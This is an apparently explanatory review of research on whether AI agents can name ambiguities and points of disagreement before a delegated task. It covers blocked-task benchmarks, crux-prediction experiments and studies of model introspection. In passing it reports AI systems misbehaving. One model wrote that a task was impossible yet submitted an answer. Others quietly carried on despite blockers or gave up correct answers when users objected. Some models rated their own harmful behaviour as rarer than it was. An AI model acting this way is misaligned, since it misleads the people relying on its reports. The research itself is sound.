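GPT-5.5 attempted 64 blocked command-line tasks. It identified the problem in 54 of them (84.4%) but earned full credit in only 26 (40.6%). Some of the difference comes from the strict scoring, which gave no credit to an agent that stopped but stated the wrong reason. But GPT-5.5 also often recorded the problem in its working notes and then failed to respond properly.

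Trinh and colleagues saw the same weakness in Claude Opus 4.6. When it had no way to ask for help, it sometimes wrote that a database task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway. More strangely, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used a column for economic resilience which, according to the background documents, did not exist.

The 84.4% may be the more relevant of GPT-5.5's two scores for an advance list, because the list only requires the model to report a problem, and the person decides what to do about it. But GPT-5.5 identified these problems while working, so the score doesn't show how many it would have named beforehand.

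Traps were the hardest type of blocked task. Chen and colleagues report results by type on a more lenient score, which does not require the right reason. An automated search for a better harness (the software around the model) rewarded both kinds of correct behaviour. After this search, GPT-5.5 still passed only four of nine command-line traps and five of 21 shop traps. It passed 65% to 97% of the other blocked tasks at the command line and 67% to 68% in the shop. It passed none of 11 new shop traps, with or without an improved harness.

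The samples are small, with one attempt per task, and the traps may have been harder for other reasons. Still, the difficulty may plausibly come from the evidence appearing late, because an agent that meets a trap has already started work and must notice that a new fact undermines that work, then abandon it.

An agent can expose each of the shop traps by reading records, without changing anything, but it also has to compare what it reads. In the example of the wrong customer, it has to read both the order and the customer's profile and notice that they don't match. An agent could also open both sales tables and miss the clash if it didn't compare their totals.

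### Looking around before writing the list

The practical remedy is to let the model read files and query data, without changing anything, before it writes the list. Some programming agents already have a read-only planning mode that could serve this purpose. McCarthy's cautious program, which searches for further facts before it carries out its plan, follows the same idea.

For the sales report, the agent could find the clash with two short queries that add up one region's sales in each table. It could then add a specific question to the list: "The order table gives $4.1 million for the north and the invoice table gives $3.8 million. Which one do you report from?" The manager can answer that in seconds, but would probably have no useful answer to "Are there any data issues I should know about?"

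The results on database tasks suggest that read-only access before the task starts could recover much of the lost recall. With full access, Claude Opus 4.6 could inspect tables, look up definitions and run queries, and its recall rose from 11% to 61%. Answering a question from a database mostly involves reading, so a read-only agent could see nearly all the information behind that increase. It might still find fewer blockers than an agent doing the task, because some gaps become obvious only when the agent tries to write the final query and lacks a value it needs.

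Nobody appears to have measured this directly. A suitable experiment would compare the ambiguities a model lists from the description alone, those it lists after a read-only look, and the questions it asks while doing the task. Chen and colleagues did something slightly similar when they used a separate read-only check to ask GPT-5.5 for the probability that a task was feasible. Given a random pair of one feasible and one blocked task, GPT-5.5 gave the feasible task the higher probability 89% of the time at the command line and 63% of the time in the shop, compared with 50% for guessing. But a single probability for a whole task does not tell a person what to settle, and Chen and colleagues did not test a model that had not looked first.

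Indirect evidence favours exploring the task first. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 asked fewer questions than Qwen 3 Coder because it explored the code first. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tests AI systems in invented worlds where knowledge from training is of little use. In its programming world, no run scored above 15.7% before exploring, but the best run reached 89.0% after four rounds of exploration. Extra turns of thinking without feedback from the world were not a substitute for exploration.

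The same test suggests that the model should choose what to examine. The median score was 67.4% when the systems designed their own experiments and 5.7% when they received a fixed series drawn from templates. A standard checklist would probably do better on a real company's database, which is far less strange than these worlds. Still, a checklist that has every agent open the same five files could easily miss the second sales table.

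The look can be short. *Knowing When to Stop*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), placed faults such as read-only folders and missing software packages in otherwise solvable programming tasks. When there was a clear point at which the agent had seen enough to identify the fault, it came after an average of about 7.5 steps, out of a possible 80. Of the runs that needed outside help, 98.6% reached that point, yet a third of them continued until they ran out of steps. These were technical faults, not unclear instructions, so the right number of steps for an advance list could be quite different.

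Agents also tend to explore for too long when they only need information. *JET* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about codebases. It had them answer after every step, and on many questions the answers stopped improving while the agents kept searching. Each extra step also takes more computation than the last, because the model has to process a longer record. A limit on steps therefore seems sensible for a preliminary look, though no one has established what it should be.

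A model will miss some problems however long it looks before starting work. In the tests of technical faults, an agent had enough evidence that a package was missing only after it had tried and failed to install or download it, and a read-only agent isn't allowed to try. In the sales example, the exchange-rate question depends on which table the manager chooses, so the model may need to write a second list after the manager has answered the first.

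## Testing whether models can name their own points of disagreement in advance

To list the refund problem before starting the sales report, a model would have to predict where its own runs will diverge. In October 2026, Reber and colleagues published the most direct test of this ability so far. They had models name cruxes before forecasting basketball games and world events, then compared those lists with the disagreements in the finished forecasts.

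### Why a single run cannot show a crux

One of the forecasting questions was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. A rival airline's recent bankruptcy is a crux if some runs treat it as a warning for Frontier and others don't, because that disagreement can explain why some runs give a higher probability than others. Frontier's cash reserves matter a great deal to the answer, but they are not a crux if every run takes the same view of them. A single run takes one position on each point, so a reader can't tell from it which positions would change in the next run.

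An important fact is not always a crux. In Hammad and Nojiri's physics test, all ten runs of a model misused the same range of masses, so comparing the runs would not have exposed the mistake.

Runs can also disagree on a crux and still reach the same conclusion. One run might pick a team because it predicts few turnovers (losses of the ball before a shot), while another predicts many turnovers and picks the same team for its rebounding. Reber and colleagues therefore compared every pair of runs, including pairs that picked the same winner.

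### Asking first, reading one run, comparing many

The method that needs the fewest resources is to ask a model to name the points of disagreement before any runs begin. For each basketball game, the researchers sent five differently worded prompts. One asked for at least 12 points of disagreement, another for facts that could produce an upset, and another for contributions from four imagined experts.

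In a second method, a model reads one finished run, chosen at random, and lists the factual premises, or cruxes, that the forecast depends on. This produced about 12 cruxes per game.

The method that takes the most computation compares many runs. A model reads two finished forecasts and lists their cruxes, the facts on which they contradict each other, then does the same for every other pair. With *n* runs there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so nine runs make 36. Each pair yielded between four and five cruxes on average, or about 160 per game, many of them paraphrases of one another. After the researchers grouped the paraphrases, two runs gave 4 distinct cruxes and nine gave 28. The count showed no sign of levelling off, so nine runs had probably not revealed every point on which the model's forecasts could disagree.

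All three methods store a crux as a yes/no question with two opposing answers. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free-throw performance would be decisive. One crux from the comparison of runs was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers against Arizona State on 7 March.

The price differences are small in absolute terms. For each game, the five predictions cost about 1.2 cents, reading one run costs about a tenth of a cent, and the 36 comparisons cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents. These figures exclude the cost of producing the runs, which would be the largest expense in a long agent task.

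### What the models knew when they predicted

The 59 games came from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and the models made every forecast before it began. A model with web search first wrote three scouting reports on each team, in the styles of a traditional analyst, a statistician and a tactical specialist. Each run used one report on each team, so the 3 × 3 combinations gave nine runs per game. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, wrote the forecasts, predicted the cruxes and extracted the actual ones from the finished runs.

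GPT-5.4 nano had all six reports for the game when it predicted the cruxes, so it already had all the information that the runs would be given. This was not true of Claude Opus 4.6 when it had only the description of a database task.

The other 15 questions came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and covered subjects such as elections, migration and the film industry. GPT-5 nano forecast each question in 30 separate runs, except one question that had 29, and did new web searches in every run. The larger GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes from the question text alone, so it was predicting another model's disagreements, some of them about news it could not see.

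Only the games test whether a model can predict its own disagreements, and they do so imperfectly because no two runs of a game used the same combination of reports. The reports sometimes conflict. Two gave Iowa State's record as 27–7, and the third gave it as 26–6. Some of the cruxes may therefore reflect differences between the reports rather than the model's own variability.

Another weakness is that the prompts for the games mainly asked where reasonable analysts would disagree, not where the model's own runs would. One prompt told the model that many analysts had "this same evidence", although each run was given only a third of it. Only one of the eleven Metaculus prompts asked the model to imagine many copies of itself answering, and a different model wrote the forecasts for that one.

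### Matching two lists of questions

Two lists can express the same crux in different words, so the researchers needed a way to decide which entries matched. For each game or Metaculus question, the procedure had four steps:

1. Draw 25 cruxes at random from the predicted list and 25 from the list that came from comparing runs (the discovered cruxes).
2. Score all 1,225 pairs among these 50 with a reranker, a model built to judge how well two texts match. Two cruxes match if settling one would necessarily settle the other.
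3. Group the cruxes by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups, and stop at the grouping that stays the same over the widest range of similarity.
4. Count the groups, or clusters, that contain cruxes from both lists. Their share of all clusters is the overlap.

The reranker needed an estimated 86 times less computing than a language model acting as judge. The 50 cruxes formed about 20 clusters per game on average, but only about five per Metaculus question.

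The overlap is hard to interpret by itself because a crux that matches no other forms its own cluster, which cannot include cruxes from both lists. Many unmatched cruxes therefore keep the overlap low, regardless of which list each crux came from. To account for this, Reber and colleagues calculated a baseline for each game or question. They kept the clusters fixed, shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the cruxes, and measured the overlap again.

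Suppose there are *N* cruxes in total, *n* of them predicted. After a shuffle, the chance that a cluster of *c* cruxes contains both kinds is:

chance = 1 − [C(*N* − *n*, *c*) + C(*n*, *c*)] ÷ C(*N*, *c*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The square brackets count the ways all the cruxes in a cluster could come from one list. With 25 cruxes in each list, the chance that a cluster of two includes both lists is 1 − (300 + 300) ÷ 1,225, or 0.51. A direct count gives the same result. Whichever list the first crux comes from, 25 of the other 49 come from the opposite list, and 25 ÷ 49 is also 0.51.

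The chance is zero for a cluster of one, about 0.51 for a cluster of two and about 0.98 for a cluster of six. The baseline is the average of these chances over all clusters. If the 50 cruxes formed ten clusters of one, five of two and five of six, the baseline would be (10 × 0 + 5 × 0.51 + 5 × 0.98) ÷ 20, or about 37%. No pair of lists could score above 50% on those clusters, because half of them contain a single crux.

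### The results

The table shows how much the cruxes from the two methods that use less compute overlapped with the discovered ones. The last column counts the games or questions whose overlap was below their own baseline.

| Forecasts | Cruxes compared with the discovered ones | Overlap | Baseline | Below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 |
| | Read from one run | 18.8% | 25.1% | 47 of 59 |
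| Metaculus | Named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 |
| | Read from one run | 48.5% | 44.0% | 2 of 15 |

The cruxes named in advance fell far short of the baseline in both sets of forecasts. In the median game, only 10.5% of clusters contained both kinds of crux, and in nine games none did. Overlap was higher on Metaculus, where the cruxes formed a few large clusters. Large clusters usually contain cruxes from both lists even after a shuffle, so the higher overlap does not mean that GPT-5.4 predicted better there.

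Cruxes from a single run came much closer to the baseline in the games and matched it on Metaculus. To keep this comparison fair, the researchers removed any discovered crux that came from a pair including that run. When they rescored the advance cruxes against the same reduced lists, the results were similar in the games (14.6% against a baseline of 41.4%), and the gap was smaller on Metaculus (35.1% against 56.9%).

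Part of the improvement in the games comes from a lower baseline, because one run supplies only about 12 cruxes and the advance list supplied 25. The share of discovered cruxes with at least one match in the other list is closer to a measure of recall. In the games, this share was 25.7% for the 25 cruxes named in advance and 28.6% for the 12 or so from a single run. One finished run was therefore about as informative as an advance list twice as long, but both missed most of the points on which the model's runs disagreed.

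Reading all nine runs separately and pooling the results covered 55% of the discovered cruxes, even though the researchers again scored only 25 entries. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having several runs, whether or not a model reads them in pairs.

### What "below the baseline" means

Reber and colleagues summarize their result by saying that the models do worse than a random shuffle. The shuffle randomly redistributes the cruxes that the two methods have already produced, which gives the overlap one would expect if both lists were random samples from a single source. Doing worse than the shuffle therefore does not mean doing worse than random guessing.

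If a model ignored the basketball game and listed 25 questions about cooking, none would match the discovered cruxes, so the overlap would be zero. The baseline could still be well above zero, because the cooking questions would match one another. An overlap of 13.4% can therefore be much better than blind guessing and still be far below a baseline of 39.2%. Measuring how much better would require a different comparison, for instance with cruxes the model had written for another game.

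The low overlap does show that the two lists differ systematically. The variety of the discovered cruxes alone doesn't explain it, because two random halves of them overlapped with each other 3.4 times as much as the predicted list overlapped with the discovered one. For two halves of the predicted list, the figure was 4.4 times.

These results don't show that any individual prediction was wrong. The predicted cruxes seem sensible, and many may well have affected the outcome. A prediction could also have matched a crux outside the 25 that the researchers scored, since each predicted list held 63 to 86 distinct cruxes per game and each discovered list held 137 to 197.

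### Whether wording explains the gap

The predicted cruxes were less specific than the discovered ones. In the games, 66% of the predicted cruxes made a general claim, such as that Kentucky turns the ball over often, and 32% stated a value, such as a turnover rate of 12.0%, compared with 91% of the discovered cruxes. The low overlap might therefore mean only that the model had identified the right subject in vaguer terms.

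To test this, the researchers asked for specific cruxes, and 97% of GPT-5.4 nano's new predictions stated a value. The gap between overlap and baseline shrank to 16.4 points, compared with 24.7 points when they reran the original prompt the same day. The gap narrowed because of the baseline, which fell from about 42% to 33%, presumably because specific cruxes match one another less often and so form smaller clusters. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so the model's more precise questions didn't match more of the actual disagreements.

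The gap also stayed about the same, at 26.9 points, after a model rewrote the discovered cruxes with less detail. When the model rewrote both lists, the gap fell to 15.3 points, though some of that drop could come from giving both lists the same writing style.

The definition of a match made little difference. Reber and colleagues illustrate three levels of strictness with forecasts about oil:

- At the strictest level, two cruxes must ask the same question. "Will world demand for oil still be growing in ten years?" matches "Will it have peaked by then?"
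- At the middle level, used for the main results, settling one crux must settle the other. A question about whether electric cars will make up most new car sales does not match the one about oil demand, because someone could answer it without knowing what happens to demand.
- At the broadest level, settling either crux must end the same dispute. The question about electric cars now matches if two forecasters disagree about oil demand only because they disagree about electric cars.

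In the games, the gap was 27.8 points at the strictest level, 25.9 at the middle level and 28.4 at the broadest. In the 29 games where the runs had picked different winners, the overlap was still below the baseline, at 16.0% against 40.5%.

The researchers then matched the cruxes by the evidence behind them instead of by their wording. A model wrote a statement of the evidence for each crux, and the reranker compared the statements. The gap was between 20.1 and 24.3 points, depending on how strictly the reranker matched them, compared with 22.9 when it matched the same cruxes by wording. About 75% of the statements for discovered cruxes cited a season statistic, a ranking or a record, compared with 11% of those for predicted cruxes.

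This last difference suggests that the model, when asked in advance, listed general considerations that any analyst might raise about a game, such as fatigue, coaching and free throws. The finished forecasts instead differed over particular figures that one run had used and another had not. In the sales report example, this would be like asking the manager whether the data is reliable when the runs differ over whether to subtract a refund from March or April.

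### Other models and a model's own runs

The result also held when three open-weight models replaced GPT-5.4 nano, with each model writing the forecasts, predicting the cruxes and extracting them. The overlap was below the baseline for all three: 38.3% against 52.3% for Qwen3 32B, 14.4% against 30.3% for Gemma 4 31B, and 11.5% against 18.6% for gpt-oss-120b. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the models wrote different numbers of cruxes and the comparisons used 25 cruxes per list for Qwen but 12 for the other two.

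To test whether a model has special insight into its own runs, the researchers assigned each of the three jobs (forecasting, predicting and extracting) to either GPT-5.4 nano or Qwen3 32B, in every combination. A model with such insight should predict the cruxes of its own forecasts better than the cruxes of the other model's forecasts. The advantage averaged roughly one percentage point and was statistically significant in only two of six comparisons. Predictions also scored about one point higher when the same model had extracted the discovered cruxes, probably because the predicted and extracted cruxes shared a writing style.

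By contrast, changing which model extracted the cruxes moved the gap by 6 to 14 points. From the same basketball forecasts, GPT-5.4 nano extracted about 160 cruxes per game and Qwen3 32B extracted 59. What counts as a disagreement therefore depends heavily on which model extracts it, so a fair comparison of two predictors needs the same extractor for both.

These models were not trained to predict their own behaviour, unlike those in some research on introspection, and they apparently had little private knowledge of it. Asking one model where another's runs will disagree would probably be almost as accurate as asking the model itself.

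### How far the result reaches

The study never gave a leading model all the evidence. The models that read the scouting reports were small or openly available, and GPT-5.4, which is more capable, saw only the Metaculus questions. For Frontier, both lists mentioned cash, debts coming due and demand for air travel. The discovered cruxes also included facts found online during the runs, such as a bankruptcy-risk score of 0.38 and the restructuring of Spirit Airlines. GPT-5.4 could have named these only if it had learned them in training. A model that had searched the web first, as an agent might explore a database, could have done better.

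Weak forecasters may also disagree for reasons that are hard to predict. One Frontier forecast, written on 1 March 2026, treated the company's not having filed by 1 May as evidence against bankruptcy. Newer models would make fewer such mistakes, and their remaining disagreements might be easier to foresee. The researchers used their method on 30 forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 about the price of using AI models and found 86 distinct cruxes. But this was a demonstration, and they did not score an advance list against those cruxes. Nobody seems to have repeated the full test with a leading model of late 2026.

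The matching is also a weak point because no person checked it. To choose the reranker's instructions, the researchers compared its results with GPT-5.4 nano's judgements on 2,000 pairs of cruxes from basketball games. GPT-5.4 nano classified only 34 pairs as matches. At the middle level of strictness, the procedure put about two-thirds of those in the same cluster and kept 98% of the other pairs apart. Only three of the 34 matches joined a predicted crux to a discovered one, so the test provides little evidence about how well the procedure handles the pairs that determine the overlap. If the reranker often misses such matches, the true overlap is higher than 13.4%.

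The Metaculus results are also imprecise because they cover only 15 questions. A second set of predictions from the same prompts changed the gap by about ten points, though it stayed below the baseline. In the games, a second set changed the gap by at most about two points.

A forecast ends in a probability or a winner, and its cruxes are questions of fact. A long agent task can produce a report with many figures, and a crux such as whether to subtract refunds depends partly on what the manager wants. Reber and colleagues leave open how to define a crux for reports, plans and code changes. Some questions also arise in only some of an agent's runs, which would probably make cruxes harder to predict than in the games, where every run answers the same question from a few pages of text. But some choices in agent tasks are standard, such as whether to report gross or net sales, and a model may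 predict those more easily than which basketball statistic a run will cite.

The overlap also gives every crux the same weight. A list that names the one disagreement that decides the forecast but misses twenty trivial ones would score badly, even though it might be all a person needs. The study infers cruxes from the text of the runs and does not test them by changing a fact and rerunning the forecast to see whether the conclusion changes. Probably few forecasts depended, for example, on whether Iowa State forced exactly 23 turnovers in one game.

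### Scoring a question by how much its answer matters

A different test, *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), measures the importance of the questions that a model names. It used 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet on an event serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Earlier, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked human experts for informative questions in the debate over the risks of AI.

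Eight models each received up to ten news articles about a Polymarket question and named one smaller question that should be settled within a window of at most 30 days. A separate model then determined whether and when that had happened. The score depends on how far the market moved, using the average price in the 24 hours before the answer (*p*) and the 24 hours after it (*q*):

score = *q* log₂(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

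The result is in bits, a unit of information. It is zero if the price does not move, and it grows with the size of the move in either direction. A move from 50% to 60% scores about 0.03 bits. If nobody could tell whether the smaller question had been settled, the model scores zero. Any one price movement may be luck, so only a model's average over all 293 questions counts.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 0.016 bits, about the score for a move from 50% to 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.014 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.013. Picking a random moment within the window scored 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%, and the other five models were not reliably better than that. Choosing the moment of largest movement in each window with hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits. No model could reach that, because some of the largest movements came from surprises or noise.

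The models' scores rose with their general ability, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This gives some reason to expect better questions from newer models. But the benchmark tested only eight models, and their scores ranged from 0.009 to 0.016, with wide margins of error. The benchmark used past events, so it excluded models whose training might have included the outcomes.

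Small differences in wording could change a question's score a lot. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether any of them would be returned by the end of the year. Five models generated questions about whether police would announce an arrest or, in some versions, a similar step such as identifying or charging a suspect. The arrest of two suspects raised the market price from about 24% to 43%, and these questions each scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's question required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market had already reacted, and the question scored 0.002 bits.

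The two questions would have been almost equally useful to someone following the case, so part of the score reflects timing. Other news can also move a price in the same two days. And 64% of the named questions ended in "no" because the event did not happen before the deadline, a result that rarely moves a market much.

Dai and colleagues therefore also tested whether the answers helped other models forecast. They gave three smaller models the questions Claude Opus 4.6 had named, along with the eventual answers, and the smaller models' Brier score (the average squared error of their probabilities) improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions helped only modestly, although its market score was close to those of the top two models. Many of its high-scoring questions were about public announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence of what will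 happen.

A good score on this benchmark does not show that a model can predict where its own runs will disagree. If every run of a model expected an arrest in the Louvre case, the arrest would not be a crux in Reber and colleagues' sense, however far it moved the market. Someone about to delegate a task needs questions that the agent's runs would answer differently and whose answers would change the result. Reber and colleagues propose weighting each crux by the value of knowing its answer, but have not yet done so.

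## What models know about their own future choices and chances of success

Reber and colleagues found little sign that models predict their own behavior better than another model's. In the basketball forecasts, the advantage in predicting their own cruxes was only about one percentage point. But the test was hard, because models had to name dozens of factual disagreements. Other researchers have asked models simpler questions about themselves, such as how they would answer a prompt, which of two options they would choose and how likely they are to complete a task.

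### Training a model to predict itself

In 2024 Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can learn things about itself that nobody could learn from its behaviour alone. They used pairs of models, A and B, that had similar abilities but behaved differently. In each pair, they recorded A's answers to many prompts and trained both models on that record to predict features of A's answers, such as whether A would reply to a prompt with an odd or an even number. They then tested both models on tasks outside the training.

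A predicted its own answers better than B did, which should not have happened if the record held everything useful. When A was Llama 3 70B and B was GPT-4o, Llama was correct 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model can draw on information about itself that its recorded behaviour does not contain. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the experiment the same way but calls the overall evidence for such access mixed.

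The advantage appeared on simple features of short answers, but Binder and colleagues could not reproduce it on more complex tasks, including ones with longer outputs. Those tasks are closer to what an agent does.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. The improvement was also narrow. A model that had learned to predict how often it did something across a category of questions was no better at predicting its behaviour when it saw the exact questions.

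### Whether an outside observer does as well

Song and colleagues (2025) offered a simpler explanation for A's advantage, which is that models predict similar models well and A is most similar to itself. They compared what models say about grammar, such as whether a sentence is acceptable, with the probabilities the same models assign to sentences. A model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model had in reporting on itself.

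Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do. He attributes this to models using the same learned concepts to act and to predict their actions. He calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for a model's reports on its current internal state. In his experiments, he added the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's processing and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence about internal states, but it is little evidence of what a model will do twenty steps later.

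In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment on internal states in which models read statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The original researchers had sorted the cases into three groups by how strongly the model's internal activity favoured the learned answer, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the model's initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before any further processing, and it was right 50% of the time. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and the classifier 57%. The models could therefore have made their predictions from the words in the input, without using information about their own activity.

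This does not overturn Binder and colleagues' result, because the classifiers predicted labels for internal states, not future behaviour. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model in that experiment may have simulated itself. To say whether its answer would be odd or even, it would run part of the processing that produces the answer. They accept that this is privileged access, since an outsider cannot run the same processing. They deny only that it is introspection in the strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own states as states.

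Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a looser definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. They allow that the process could be an internal simulation of likely future actions. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini works out from its own earlier text whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. Song and colleagues objected in a second paper that anyone could draw the same conclusion from the same text. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less.

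The manager doesn't need to settle what introspection is. Self-simulation would work very well for listing likely ambiguities in advance, because the model would in effect work through a short version of the refund step and report what happened. But it matters whether other models can predict the model's behavior as accurately as it can, because if they can, the manager could ask any capable model for the list.

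Blandfort and Pawar tested this with nine models, running three of them both with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model showed various behaviors, mostly undesirable, under different conditions. In one test, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school subject. They then asked the models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

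| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

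Predictions were no less accurate when the question left out the model itself. The leading models in the test (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. When the models had only a description and a high rate was harmful, they estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general.

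So the manager would probably learn as much by asking "Where do AI agents tend to differ on a report like this?" as by asking "Where will your own runs differ?" But neither general knowledge about models nor a model's predictions about itself was much use on the tests most like agent work, in which a model served customers with tools and had to follow a company's policy. Nearly all the reliable variation on these tests was specific to each model. The average of other models' behaviour had correlations of only −0.09 and 0.38 with the target model's behaviour on the two versions of the test, and the models' predictions about themselves did no better overall, at 0.11 and 0.22.

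### Predicting a choice between two options

Whether to subtract refunds is a choice between two defensible rules. Lindsey describes a closely matching test from 2024, in which Laine and colleagues gave models situations where two rules applied equally well and asked each model which rule it would use. All the models did only marginally better than chance. Several, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well at the easier task of predicting their answers to hypothetical prompts.

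A model can score near chance at predicting its own choices even if it knows its tendencies well. If it follows each of two rules in half its runs, no one can predict a single run correctly more than half the time. Its most useful prediction would be that its runs will split evenly. Listing ambiguous points in advance requires that information, so a better test would have the model predict how its runs will divide.

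Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, included such questions in a benchmark of 18 models. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 a small programming problem about nested brackets and asked how likely its code was to call any of a list of standard functions. Opus put the probability at 92%, because it expected to use `max()` to track the deepest level. It did so in only one of five attempts, and in the other four it compared two numbers directly.

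Opus had mentioned this alternative in its reasoning but treated it as rare. A list written in advance could still have included the choice, and a person who cared about it could have made the decision. The mistake would do more harm if the model used its estimates to decide which choices to leave off the list. Zeng and colleagues picked this case to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

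Another of their cases shows that an irrelevant detail can change a model's choice. When Opus 4.7 wrote a function to find the largest number in a list, it used an explicit loop in two of five attempts. Zeng and colleagues then added an instruction to create three variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. Opus predicted that this instruction, which doesn't require a loop, would make no difference, but all five new attempts used an explicit loop. If a column name in the sales database can influence an agent in the same way, the model would have to know the column names and how they affect it to predict the refund choice.

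The same researchers trained small models on questions like these and found that a model did not consistently predict its own behaviour better than other models could. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, though Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b each predicted their own behaviour best.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report more encouraging results from models with no special training. They wrote ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, had each model reason through every dilemma ten times, and recorded how often it chose each action. They also asked the model to predict, without reasoning first, which action it would choose after reasoning. For comparison, they had it answer the dilemma directly, also without reasoning.

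They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the formula that Dai and colleagues used for market prices. Suppose a model chooses the first action in 80% of its reasoned runs. A prediction of 60% would be 0.13 bits away, and an immediate answer that gave the action a 30% probability would be 0.77 bits away. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to what it chose after reasoning than its immediate answers were. Across the whole set of tasks, models also predicted their own choices better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty).

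The comparison with immediate answers has another possible explanation. When Naphade and colleagues examined attention in a different model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread it more evenly over the text of the dilemma. The request may simply have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully and so reach the answer it would have reached by reasoning. That would still help with an advance list, but only for choices that need just a little more thought.

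Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the studies disagree because predicting the answer to a single prompt differs from predicting how often a model does something across many situations. When a model processes a single prompt, it has to compute much of what determines its answer, so it could in principle detect some features of that answer early. No single computation contains the model's rate of doing something across many situations. The refund choice falls between these cases because it is one decision, but the agent reaches it in a slightly different situation in each run.

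### From one answer to a long task

In the experiments on short answers and dilemmas, the prompt contained everything the model would respond to, but an agent receives new information after every action. By the time it reaches the refund step, it has looked at tables, read column names and perhaps seen an error message, any of which can change what it does next. To simulate its own run, a model would have to predict what the database will return as well as its own actions.

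Small errors then add up quickly. Suppose a model predicts each step of a run, meaning its action and the reply, with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the chance that it predicts all of the first *n* steps correctly is:

chance = 0.95ⁿ

If a model predicts each step with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of predicting all 20 steps of a task correctly and a 0.6% chance for 100 steps. To have a 90% chance of getting 20 steps right, it would need 99.5% accuracy on each step.

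Real errors probably cluster in certain tasks, so a model would predict more runs in full than the figure suggests. If it predicts three-quarters of 20-step tasks perfectly and gets a fifth of the steps wrong in the rest, its accuracy per step is still 95%, but it predicts about 75% of the runs in full. A model also doesn't need to predict the whole path to list ambiguities in advance. It can foresee the refund question without knowing in what order the agent will open the tables.

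But 95% may be too high for the environment's replies alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured how often a model correctly predicted the next response of a computer's command line, counting only turns where its reasoning contained an explicit prediction. The model was right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after it was trained to simulate environments. At 78.3% per step, the chance of predicting 20 replies in a row would be below 1% if errors were independent. The test was also easier than simulating a whole run in advance, because the model had seen the real replies to all its earlier commands before each prediction. In a full simulation, each prediction depends on the previous ones, so one wrong guess can make all the later ones wrong.

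This may partly explain the weak results on customer-service tasks. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the models in such tests saw only the opening situation, so they may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast rather than because they lacked self-knowledge.

### Scoring a stated chance of success

A person might settle for a less detailed forecast and ask how likely the agent is to succeed. Judging the accuracy of these estimates requires comparing many of them with the outcomes. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete about eighty of a hundred tasks that it gives an 80% chance of success.

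The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell tasks apart. For *N* tasks, where *pᵢ* is the estimate for task *i* and *yᵢ* is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

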